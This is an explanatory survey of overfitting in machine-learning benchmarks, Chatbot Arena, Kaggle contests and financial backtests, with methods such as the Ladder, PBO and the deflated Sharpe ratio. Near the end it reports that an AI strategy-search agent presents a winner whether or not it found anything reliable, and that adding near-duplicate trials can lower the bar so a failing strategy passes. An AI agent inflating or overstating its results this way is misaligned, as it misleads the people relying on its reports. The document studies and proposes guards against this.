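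The last column of the table is more realistic, because developers usually test all their models on the same items. If a test happens to contain many easy items, every model's score goes up. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, saw this in a machine-learning contest on the website Kaggle. When they repeatedly split the test data at random, the scores of the top 50 submissions tended to rise and fall together. They concluded that the best submissions used related models, which got roughly the same items wrong.

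Let ρ be the correlation between any two models' errors. Each error then has a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a separate part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part moves all the scores equally, so it does not affect which model wins, and it averages to zero. Only the separate parts contribute to the winner's excess. Their standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves the excess.

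### When each result guides the next attempt

The formula assumes that all N models exist before anyone sees a score. More often, a developer looks at the score, changes the model and tests it again on the same items. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and that information can shape the next model even if the developer never sees an item.

Blum and Hardt demonstrate the danger with an attack on a leaderboard for yes-or-no questions. The attacker needs no knowledge of the subject.

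1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score above 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets give.

Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these advantages. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the vote would score about 61% on the leaderboard, while the best single random submission would score less than 53%. Both would get 50% on new questions. The error from k submissions on n questions can grow in proportion to √(k/n) when each submission can use the earlier scores, but it grows only as √((log k)/n) when all the submissions are fixed in advance.

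An analyst can get a similar result without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example consisted of 10,000 random numbers and a label decided by a coin flip, so there was nothing to learn. The analyst looked for numbers that seemed to predict the label in the training data, kept those that also seemed to predict it in the held-out data, and combined the strongest 500 into a simple classifier. The classifier could only get 50% on fresh examples, but it scored over 63% on the held-out ones because the analyst had used them both to choose the numbers and to test the classifier.

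### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a program, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst use held-out data many times. The analyst works freely with the training data but can reach the held-out data only through the program.

1. The analyst submits a model, and the program computes its accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds some random noise, it returns the training accuracy.
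3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

In the second step, the analyst learns only that the model does about as well on held-out data as on training data, which reveals very little about the held-out items. In the third step, the noise hides the influence of any single item. The idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any individual. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of requests the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the amount of held-out data, as long as relatively few of the submitted models overfit.

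In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 numbers had a weak but real connection to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. But both experiments used looser settings than the proof requires. Thresholdout also needs training data from the same source as the held-out data. Benchmarks for language models rarely meet that condition, since the models train mostly on text from the internet.

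### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards, which have to show each team's best result accurately but don't need an accurate score for every submission. The Ladder uses error rates, so lower is better.

1. A team submits its answers, and the program computes their error rate on the test items.
2. If this is lower than the team's previous best by more than a set margin, the program publishes the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
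3. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again.

A team therefore learns nothing from small ups and downs. Against the attack with random answers, the Ladder's reported scores were off by no more than expected from picking the luckiest random submission. Each improvement makes the next one harder to get by chance, so the attacker sees only a few new scores. The right margin is hard to guess before a contest, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It compares each new submission with the previous best item by item and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference.

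They tried this version of the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, and the rankings barely changed. The contest had seen little overfitting, so the trial shows that the Ladder does no harm in ordinary use, but not that it was needed.

The Ladder can also fail. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness that leads to severe overfitting when the test is small. A team can also open several accounts and get a separate set of scores for each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy then grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

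### Overfitting in Kaggle competitions

Kaggle guards against overfitting from repeated submissions by splitting the hidden test items into two parts, usually at random. During a contest, the public leaderboard shows scores on one part. Scores on the other, private part decide the winner, and contestants see them only at the end. If overfitting has still occurred, public scores should be higher than private ones.

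*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little sign of overfitting. In most of the 34 contests it studied most closely, all scored by accuracy, the average gap between the two scores was within 2 points and was about as likely to favour the private score as the public one. Five contests had larger gaps. One of them had not split its test data at random, and the other four had very small test sets. One of these four had about 4,000 test items, but they all came from brain recordings of just seven people.

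Overfitting should be worst among the leading submissions, which have usually been tuned the most. In the four most popular contests scored on accuracy, one of which had 35,000 submissions, scores in the top 10% were off by at most about 1 point. Some of these gaps were too large to be due to chance, but with hundreds of thousands of test items, even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

There are well-known exceptions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on Higgs boson data in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. In *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a benchmark for search engines, the top public entry would be expected to come third or fourth on private queries. But there were only 45 private queries, and the leader of a close contest often drops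 on a second test by chance alone. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) warns that contestants can easily overfit a public leaderboard, and illustrates this with the competitions that had the largest gaps. Those competitions are the extremes of a long list, so they are weak evidence about the typical contest.

Blum and Hardt suggest one reason overfitting is often mild. A contestant who uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one is in effect following the Ladder's rule. Most of the contests also had large tests. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, and many language model benchmarks are far smaller. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a visual puzzle contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they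 acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

The Kaggle result does not cover distribution shift, because the public and private items came from the same source. In a harder check, researchers built a new version of the test set for the image benchmark ImageNet from scratch, and models ranked in nearly the same order as before. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls this a deep surprise after years of heavy reuse of the original test set.

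### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models, visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. A lead of 10 points means winning just over 51% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Several members of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

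To measure the benefit of choosing the best of several entries, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also ran a simulation, but the paper reports its results inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20 versions.

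Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores instead of a realistic one. It estimated the true gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said this gain would fade as new votes came in. It added that the error bars of the two identical copies overlapped, that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024.

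Both sides are right about the identical copies. Their ratings differed only by chance, and a company that can choose which rating to publish benefits from chance. The error bars of about 21 points imply a standard error of about 11. By the formula for the largest error, the better of two identical copies would be rated about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. With 3,000 votes each, the errors would be smaller and the figure closer to Arena's.

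New votes can correct a rating that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the version suits Arena's voters without being better in general. Arena thinks it is good that companies can test many versions to find their best model. Singh and colleagues fear that companies instead find the model best suited to Arena. In one experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment is evidence that training on Arena data helps with similar requests, but it doesn't measure how much any company's Arena rating rose.

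Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private result and to limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, does neither. Arena lets every company test multiple versions and shares each company's results with it privately. If a model was tested before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

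### Training for the task

Developers can also prepare a model for a test by training it on similar questions, or by choosing the training data that give the best benchmark scores, without seeing the answers or trying many versions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They don't consider it cheating, but it makes scores hard to compare, because some models have had much more of this training than others.

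They tested 56 base models on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θT + r

where A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to train it, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. T is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The fit determines α, c and θ, and θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computing power. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

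Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing on MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples before testing on GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. The newer models had apparently scored higher mainly because their earlier training had already included similar material.

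Leaked answers could also have given newer models an advantage, so the researchers looked at two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual format, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, with all the options listed, newer models were ahead by about as much as on MMLU. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so practice with multiple-choice questions is the better explanation.

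Practice on school maths problems is useful if someone wants a model to solve them, and the higher score is real. But the score is misleading as evidence that newer models learn more from the same computing power or reason better in general. Giving models equal practice makes the comparison fairer, but outsiders can do this only with models they can train. Developers still have a strong incentive to prepare models for tests. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks.

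### Saturation and secret tests

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer tell the best models apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks. They divided the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by the standard error of the difference to get a ratio R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), so it is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

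The count of 29 depends on an unusual formula for the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items, n, with √n to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, which makes the standard error much larger. On a 500-item test where the leading models score about 90%, a 5-point gap between first and fifth would count as high saturation, even though it would be statistically significant under the ordinary formula. When they used n instead, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, but the order of the benchmarks changed little. Comparisons between types of benchmark are therefore more reliable than the count itself.

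Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues expected private benchmarks, which keep their test items secret, to last longer than public ones, but found no meaningful difference. They conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation.

The evidence for this is thin, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, a 95% confidence interval for the true saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. Secrecy could therefore make a large difference that the study would probably not detect. The top models may also be hard to separate because they have all mastered the task, so saturation does not necessarily mean that scores are inflated. A secret test cannot prevent saturation of this kind, and should not.

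Still, the conclusion is plausible, because secrecy prevents only some ways of inflating a score. It keeps test items out of training data, which prevents the memorisation seen with SWE-bench. But a company can still test 27 versions and publish the best, use each score to guide the next attempt, or train on similar questions. A secret test therefore also needs a supply of new items and a limit on how many scores each developer can see. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests and hidden subsets that change over time.

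## Backtest overfitting in quantitative finance

A backtest is a simulation of how a trading strategy would have performed on past market data. One common strategy is to own a stock whenever its short-term average price, say over the last 20 days, is above its longer-term average, say over the last 100. The backtest goes through old prices day by day, works out when an investor following this rule would have bought and sold, and adds up the profits and losses. Investors treat the result much like a benchmark score, as evidence of how the strategy will do in future.

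Analysts usually summarise a strategy's performance in a backtest with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 6% a year, with a standard deviation of 12%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5. To convert a daily ratio to an annual one, analysts multiply it by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year.

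### Why finance is prone to overfitting

Real trading signals are weak, partly because traders compete to exploit them, so it takes a long record to tell a good strategy from a lucky one. López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, calculates that an observed annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 10.8 years of daily returns before an analyst can be 95% confident that the true ratio is above zero. With monthly returns it would take 11.0 years, so measuring returns more often barely shortens the record needed.

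Unlike maths benchmarks, which can be extended with new questions, backtests of trading strategies rely on a single market history. Holding out part of that history for testing works badly. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* that an experienced researcher knows how markets behaved in the held-out years and may unintentionally design the strategy to suit them. Holding out the latest years also removes the data most likely to resemble the future, and a short held-out period gives a very noisy result.

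Trials, meanwhile, take very little effort to run. Even the simple moving-average rule has at least five settings: the lengths of the two averaging periods, the thresholds for buying and selling, and the loss at which to close the position. Combining different values of these settings across thousands of securities gives billions of possible backtests.

### How good a worthless strategy can look

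The formula for the expected best of several tries applies to Sharpe ratios. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, the standard error of its measured annual ratio is about 1/√y, where y is the number of years of data. With five years, that is 0.45. The best of 45 independent strategies is on average 2.24 standard errors above the mean, which gives a ratio of 2.24 × 0.45, or about 1.0. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates that a researcher who tries 45 worthless strategies on five years of data should therefore expect the best one to have a Sharpe ratio of about 1. For comparison, a broad index of hedge funds had a ratio of 0.99 in López de Prado's data.

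With two years of data, trying seven strategies is enough to produce a Sharpe ratio of 1. With 1,000 strategies, keeping the expected best Sharpe ratio down to 1 would take more than ten years of data.

Bailey and colleagues illustrate the danger with a seasonal strategy. They generated 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, as a random walk, so no pattern in them could predict future changes. They then tested 8,800 combinations of the day of the month to trade, the number of days to hold the position, the point at which to cut losses, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best combination had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard significance test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% chance that the true ratio was below zero.

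A ratio of 1.27 is roughly what the best of 100 independent strategies would reach in four years. The 8,800 combinations were equivalent to far fewer independent strategies because many of them held almost the same positions.

In the simplest case, an overfitted strategy earns nothing in future, but it can also lose money. If a price tends to return to its long-run level, a strategy that did unusually well in the backtest may have profited from a temporary move that later reverses. When Bailey and colleagues simulated such prices, the strategies with the highest Sharpe ratios in the first half of the data tended to have the lowest in the second.

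### The probability of backtest overfitting

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the chance that the strategy with the best results on one part of the historical data falls below the median on the rest. Bailey and colleagues' method for estimating it requires the returns of every strategy the researcher tried. With 16 blocks of data, the procedure is as follows.

1. Put the returns in a table, with a column for each of the N strategies and a row for each day.
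2. Cut the table by date into 16 blocks of equal length. With four years of data, each block covers about three months.
3. Choose eight blocks as the training half and use the other eight as the test half. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each split, find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio on the training half. Rank it among all N strategies on the test half, counting from 1 for the worst.
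5. Divide that rank by N + 1 to get the relative rank ω, and calculate λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)). This is negative if the winner fell below the median.
6. The PBO is the share of splits in which λ is negative.

Suppose the strategy that did best of 100 on the training half ranks 30th from the bottom on the test half. Then ω is 30/101, or 0.30, and λ is −0.86. Because λ is negative, this split counts towards the PBO. Across all the splits, each block is in the training half as often as in the test half, so the result does not depend on which period someone chose to hold out.

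For the seasonal strategy on random prices, the PBO was 55%. Bailey and colleagues then generated new prices with a real effect, in which returns were higher in the first five days of each month. The best strategy's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, not much higher than before, but the PBO was only 13%.

Worthless strategies have a PBO of about 50% on average, because winning on one half of the data gives no information about the ranking on the other half. A PBO of 40% is therefore a bad result, and Bailey and colleagues suggest the customary 5% as the limit. In one test, they adjusted 100 random strategies so that each had a ratio of exactly zero over the whole period. Any strategy that won on one half then had to lose on the other, so the PBO was close to 100%.

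In further tests, they made one strategy truly good and adjusted all the others to zero in the same way.

| Strategies | Days of data | PBO if the good strategy's ratio is 1 | PBO if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 70–80% | 10–20% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 75–85% | 20–30% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 40–50% | 0–4% |

Even when one of 100 strategies was good, four years of data were often not enough to identify it unless it was extremely good. Adding data helped much more than reducing the number of trials.

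The method assumes that the researcher supplies every strategy tried. Leaving out failures distorts the ranking and makes overfitting look less likely. Adding strategies that were bound to fail also makes the winner look better, because it lowers the median. PBO can also be high when all the strategies are good but nearly identical, because the winner's rank on the test half is then a matter of chance.

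The large number of splits can also give a false sense of precision. Bailey and colleagues calculate that 12,870 splits keep the error in the PBO below one percentage point, but this assumes the splits are independent, although they all rearrange the same 16 blocks. The method cannot show how a strategy would perform in market conditions that did not occur in those four years, or detect mistakes in the backtest itself, such as trading costs that are set too low.

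### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, propose a correction that needs only a few summary figures. It starts with the ratio that the luckiest of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

SR₀ = M√V

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the N trials, and M is the expected maximum in standard deviations, which was 2.24 for 45 strategies. The deflated ratio then measures how convincingly the chosen strategy's ratio, SR, exceeds that benchmark:

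DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4)SR²)]

Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, and T is the number of returns. SR and SR₀ must use the same period as the returns, so daily returns require daily Sharpe ratios. The skewness, γ₃, is negative when extreme losses are more common than extreme gains. The kurtosis, γ₄, is higher when extreme returns of either kind are more common, and it is 3 for a normal distribution.

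Skewness and kurtosis matter because some strategies make small, steady gains and occasionally lose a lot, and a short record may make them look safer than they are. López de Prado describes a fund with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59 over two years. If its returns were normally distributed, he would be 98% confident that its true ratio was above zero. With the fund's actual skewness of −2.4 and kurtosis of 10.2, his confidence falls to 91%.

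*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a tutorial with code, gives the inputs for an example in which a researcher picks the best of 100 strategies, whose annual Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5. The chosen strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days, and its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10.

The expected maximum for 100 trials is 2.53, so the annual benchmark is √0.5 × 2.53, or 1.79. Dividing the annual Sharpe ratios by √252 gives daily values of 0.157 for the strategy and 0.113 for the benchmark. The numerator is 0.0448 × √1249, or 1.58, and the denominator is 1.24, which gives a ratio of 1.28. Φ(1.28) is 0.90, so the strategy misses the usual threshold of 0.95 despite its annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5.

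| Inputs | Annual benchmark SR₀ | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| Normal returns | 1.79 | 0.94 |
| Variance of 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| Only 10 of the 100 trials reported, same variance | 1.11 | 0.99 |

The 0.90 means that a strategy whose true ratio equaled the benchmark would have a 10% chance of producing a result this good. This is different from the chance that the strategy is worthless, which also depends on how common good strategies are among those that people try. The formula leaves that out.

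The variance is another weak point. If all 100 strategies were worthless, luck alone would give their Sharpe ratios a variance of about 0.2 over five years. A variance of 0.5 suggests that some strategies are better than others, and the formula then sets a higher benchmark than luck would justify. The formula also assumes the trials are independent, so an analyst with many similar strategies has to estimate how many independent trials they amount to.

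### Unrecorded trials

The last row of the table shows that a researcher can turn a failure into a clear pass by leaving 90 trials out of the count. Both methods depend on a complete record of trials, but Bailey and colleagues write that publications almost never state how many were run. They compare this omission to an old fraud. A swindler emails a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half that prices will rise next month and half that they will fall. Each month he writes again only to those who received the correct forecast, and splits them the same way. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and may want him to manage their savings.

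Researchers can also undercount trials without being dishonest. They may adopt a rule from a book whose author tried hundreds, or inherit a strategy from a colleague. In *QuantCortex*, Chan and Lee (2026) audited a weekly fund-trading strategy that predates their study and state that the number of earlier trials is unknown. Without that number, nobody can calculate a reliable deflated Sharpe ratio for the strategy.

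New data avoid backtest overfitting because no earlier trial could have used them. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk for presenting a strategy at a conference and promising to publish its results on the next six months of data. But over six months, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1.4, so such a test can reveal only a very large success or failure.

### What happened after the backtest

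*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), by Thomas Wiecki and colleagues, compared backtests with later performance for 888 trading algorithms from Quantopian, a website where members of the public wrote and backtested them. Each algorithm had at least six months of market data from after its author had finished it. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Algorithms that their authors had backtested more often also fell further short of their backtests, a pattern that overfitting would produce.

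The 2.5% is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, because six-month results are noisy. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, knowing them perfectly would still explain only about 11% of the variation over six months. However, a machine-learning model that used many features of the backtests, including volatility and the largest loss, explained 17% of the variation among algorithms it had not seen. Later performance was therefore partly predictable, but the Sharpe ratio predicted it poorly. The link between more backtests and larger shortfalls is more direct evidence of overfitting.

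Economists have published hundreds of characteristics that seem to predict which stocks will do well, such as a low price relative to profits. They usually test such a predictor, often called a factor, with a portfolio that buys the stocks predicted to do well and bets against the others. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, a 2016 paper by David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff, compares the returns from 97 predictors over three periods: the years the original researchers had studied, the gap between the end of those data and publication, and the years after publication.

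Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication, than in the original sample. The 26% is a rough upper limit on the effect of overfitting, because some traders may have learned of a predictor before publication and reduced its profits by trading on it. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to traders who read the research. This suggests that the typical published predictor's original returns were partly luck but mostly real, and that they shrank further when people traded on the research.

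### Do published factors replicate?

Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu are more pessimistic in their 2016 paper *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, which catalogued 316 factors and argued that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. Researchers had generally accepted a factor if its t-statistic, the estimated return divided by its standard error, was above about 2. That threshold is reasonable for a single test, but as Harvey and Liu explain in *Backtesting*, someone who tries 100 variables should expect a few to pass it by chance.

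Harvey, Liu and Zhu adjusted for the number of factors already tried, including an estimate of unpublished failures, and concluded that a new factor needs a t-statistic above 3. For a trading strategy, the t-statistic is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. The best of the 45 worthless strategies would have a t-statistic of 2.2, which passes the usual threshold of about 2 but not the new one. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would need nine years of data to reach 3.

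Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen came to a very different conclusion in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023). They rebuilt 153 factors with data from 93 countries and found that about 82% of the originally significant US factors replicated. Kelly and Pedersen also work for AQR, an investment firm that trades on such factors.

"Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?" uses a statistical model that starts from the assumption that a factor earns nothing beyond what its exposure to the overall market would explain. The model moves each estimate away from zero only as far as the evidence justifies, and that evidence includes the returns of similar factors. The paper sorts 153 factors into 13 groups, such as value and momentum. If ten ways of measuring whether a stock is cheap all predict higher returns, the model treats them as support for one idea.

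The disagreement is largely about how to treat a large number of factors. Harvey and colleagues treat each one as another chance for luck to produce a false discovery, while Jensen and colleagues see many of them as repeated measurements of the same few effects, so that agreement between them makes each more credible. Both can be right about different factors. A researcher who tries 50 versions of one idea has made more than one but fewer than 50 independent attempts.

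Jensen and colleagues' sample includes only published factors, so it cannot show how many ideas failed first. Rebuilding a factor from the same US history also reproduces any luck in that history. The results from other countries are therefore more persuasive, although stock markets tend to move together and so are not fully independent tests. Replication also doesn't mean that an investor can expect the published return. A factor that has lost 58% of its original return may still have a return clearly above zero before trading costs but not be worth using after them.

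### Using information from the future

A backtest can also fail through look-ahead leakage, which means using information that nobody had at the time. Splitting the data by date does not prevent it. *When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of five such errors. It tests six kinds of model on large US and Chinese stocks from 2016 to 2024, first with correct timing and then with one error at a time, keeping everything else the same.

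With correct timing, no model had a Sharpe ratio above 0.93. Two timing errors inflated the ratios. In the first, the program calculated rolling averages from days both before and after the trading date. In the second, it chose stocks using the day's high, low and closing prices but assumed it had bought them when the market opened. Each error added between 17 and 26 to the ratio for ridge regression, a simple statistical model. The first error did not affect a basic momentum rule that did not use the rolling averages, but the second added 5 or 6 to its ratio.

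The other three errors never added more than 0.5 to the Sharpe ratio. One was scaling the data using the whole period, including future years. Zhang and colleagues call these effects weak, but several are as large as the correct ratios. Some are probably noise, since the changes went in both directions. Still, an error that turns a ratio of 0.9 into 1.4 could easily go unnoticed, whereas a careful investor would immediately reject a ratio of 20.

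Chan and Lee tested a related error, in which a program chooses a portfolio at the end of the day and then credits it with that day's returns. The error sometimes made a strategy look worse, and it could reverse the ranking of strategies. For example, it would tend to raise the measured returns of a rule that buys stocks after they rise and lower those of a rule that buys them after they fall.

Language models can help find such mistakes, but they also flag sound backtests as flawed. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) used 48 pairs of backtests, each with a correct version and a flawed one that differed in a single detail. Given only the code and a general request to find problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 35 of the flawed versions but also flagged 45 of the 48 correct ones. When the request listed the possible flaws and warned that correct backtests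 were common, the model classified every one correctly. GPT-4o mini still flagged 38 correct ones after the same warning. These were short artificial examples with planted flaws, so real code may be harder.

### Language models that remember the market

Using a language model as a trader creates a new kind of look-ahead leakage. Suppose a developer tests a model released in 2026 on trading decisions from January 2023, using only news from before then. The model may still have learned during training that Nvidia's shares soared later that year. This is contamination, as with leaked benchmark answers, but here the answers are recent history and appear in many articles.

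Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies of trading with language models. The question of what the model might remember applied to 16 of them, of which 11 reported nothing about it and none covered it fully. Xu and colleagues chose the studies to represent different designs, so the counts do not estimate how common the problem is across the field. The review also did not measure how far the model's memory had raised any study's returns.

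Recall probes and tests on data after the training cutoff are no more conclusive here than for benchmarks. Returns may fall after the cutoff simply because the market changed. Hiding company names can leave enough clues to identify the companies, and it also changes the task. Developers can also train models only on text from before a certain date, if the text is reliably dated.

Xu and colleagues also found ordinary overfitting. The developers of one system, FinMem, chose its risk setting by checking which one earned the most during the test period. None of the studies corrected for multiple trials with a method such as the deflated Sharpe ratio or the PBO. Of ten studies with real market prices and fully dated tests, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. Over one year, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 1, so a ratio of 1.5 would not be statistically significant even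 if the researchers had tried only one strategy.

### Agents that search for strategies

AI agents can now carry out the whole search for a trading strategy. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) tests a system in which a language model proposes a strategy, a program backtests it, and a critic reads the result and suggests what to try next. A search of 100 candidates cost about $1.80 with GPT-4.1 and $6.80 with Claude Sonnet 5, and took 30 to 90 minutes.

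Gençay ran 53 searches and tested the chosen strategies on later data. In the 16 uncorrected searches, the system always reported its best strategy. In the other 37, it could report a strategy only if the strategy's Sharpe ratio exceeded the benchmark SR₀, which the system recalculated after every trial. With this correction, the system reported in 36 of the 37 searches that it had found nothing it could certify. On later data, the 95% confidence interval for every chosen strategy included zero.

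This does not prove that the correction was right to reject all 36. Most of the later periods lasted four years, so even a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 would usually also have an interval that included zero. The one strategy that passed had a later ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. The uncorrected searches are more informative because they show that the system presents a winner whether or not it has found anything reliable.

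Gençay also found that testing more strategies can lower the benchmark, SR₀, which depends on both the number of trials and the variance of their ratios. Adding a trial with an average result raises SR₀ slightly by increasing the number of trials, but lowers it more by reducing the variance. In the earlier worked example, adding 100 average strategies to the original 100 would lower the benchmark from 1.79 to 1.38 and raise the winner's deflated ratio from 0.90 to 0.98, so a strategy that had failed would now pass.

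An agent could do this without intending to cheat, since language models often propose near-copies of earlier ideas. In the GPT-4.1 searches, more than 60% of the candidates typically had returns almost identical to those of an earlier one. To guard against this, Gençay suggests setting a minimum for the variance in advance and never letting the benchmark fall during a search.

In *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026) at the company Ai For Alpha count only the returns a strategy earns after an agent has registered it, so earlier trials can't contaminate the evidence. They set an acceptable risk α of ever approving a worthless strategy and give each new strategy a share π of that risk. The shares can never add up to more than 1. For each strategy, a program starts with a stake of 1 and makes imaginary bets that the strategy will be profitable. It approves the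 strategy only if the stake grows to 1/(απ).

If a strategy has no edge, its stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches that level is at most απ. Across all the strategies, these chances add up to at most α, however often the agent checks the results. With 24 strategies, equal shares and an α of 5%, the stake has to reach 480.

Benhamou and colleagues tried this on 3,000 simulated histories in which none of 24 strategies had an edge. An agent that kept repeating an ordinary significance test approved at least one worthless strategy in 94.5% of the histories, while their method never did. But their method is slow, even when a strategy has a large edge. When they gave one strategy an edge of about 14% a year before costs, the method approved it in 70% of the simulations, and half of those approvals took more than nine years. The edge might have disappeared by then,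 and they warn that approval does not show that a strategy is still profitable.

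## Models that pass a test for the wrong reason

A model that has not learned the intended skill can get the top score on a benchmark, even if the answers are correct, no test data has leaked and the score is not due to luck. Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels in photographs, with equal numbers of each. In 95% of the images, the background matches the animal, grass for cows and sand for camels. A model that uses only the background gets 95% right, while one that uses only the animal's shape gets 93%, because some animals are small or partly out of view. Choosing the model with the higher score therefore means choosing the one that uses only the background.

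Both models then get new photographs, in which cows and camels are equally likely to stand on grass or sand.

| Rule | Benchmark score | Score when background and animal are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 50% |
| Shape | 93% | 93% |

The background is a shortcut, and even a model that can detect both cues may score no higher by using shape. Suppose each cue simply indicates one animal and the two cues err independently. They disagree on 11.3% of the benchmark images, and the background is right in 59% of those, so the most accurate rule on the benchmark is to always follow the background. A real model can also take into account how clear each cue is, so it would probably use both, but it would still rely too much on the background.

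### Why a random split cannot reveal a shortcut

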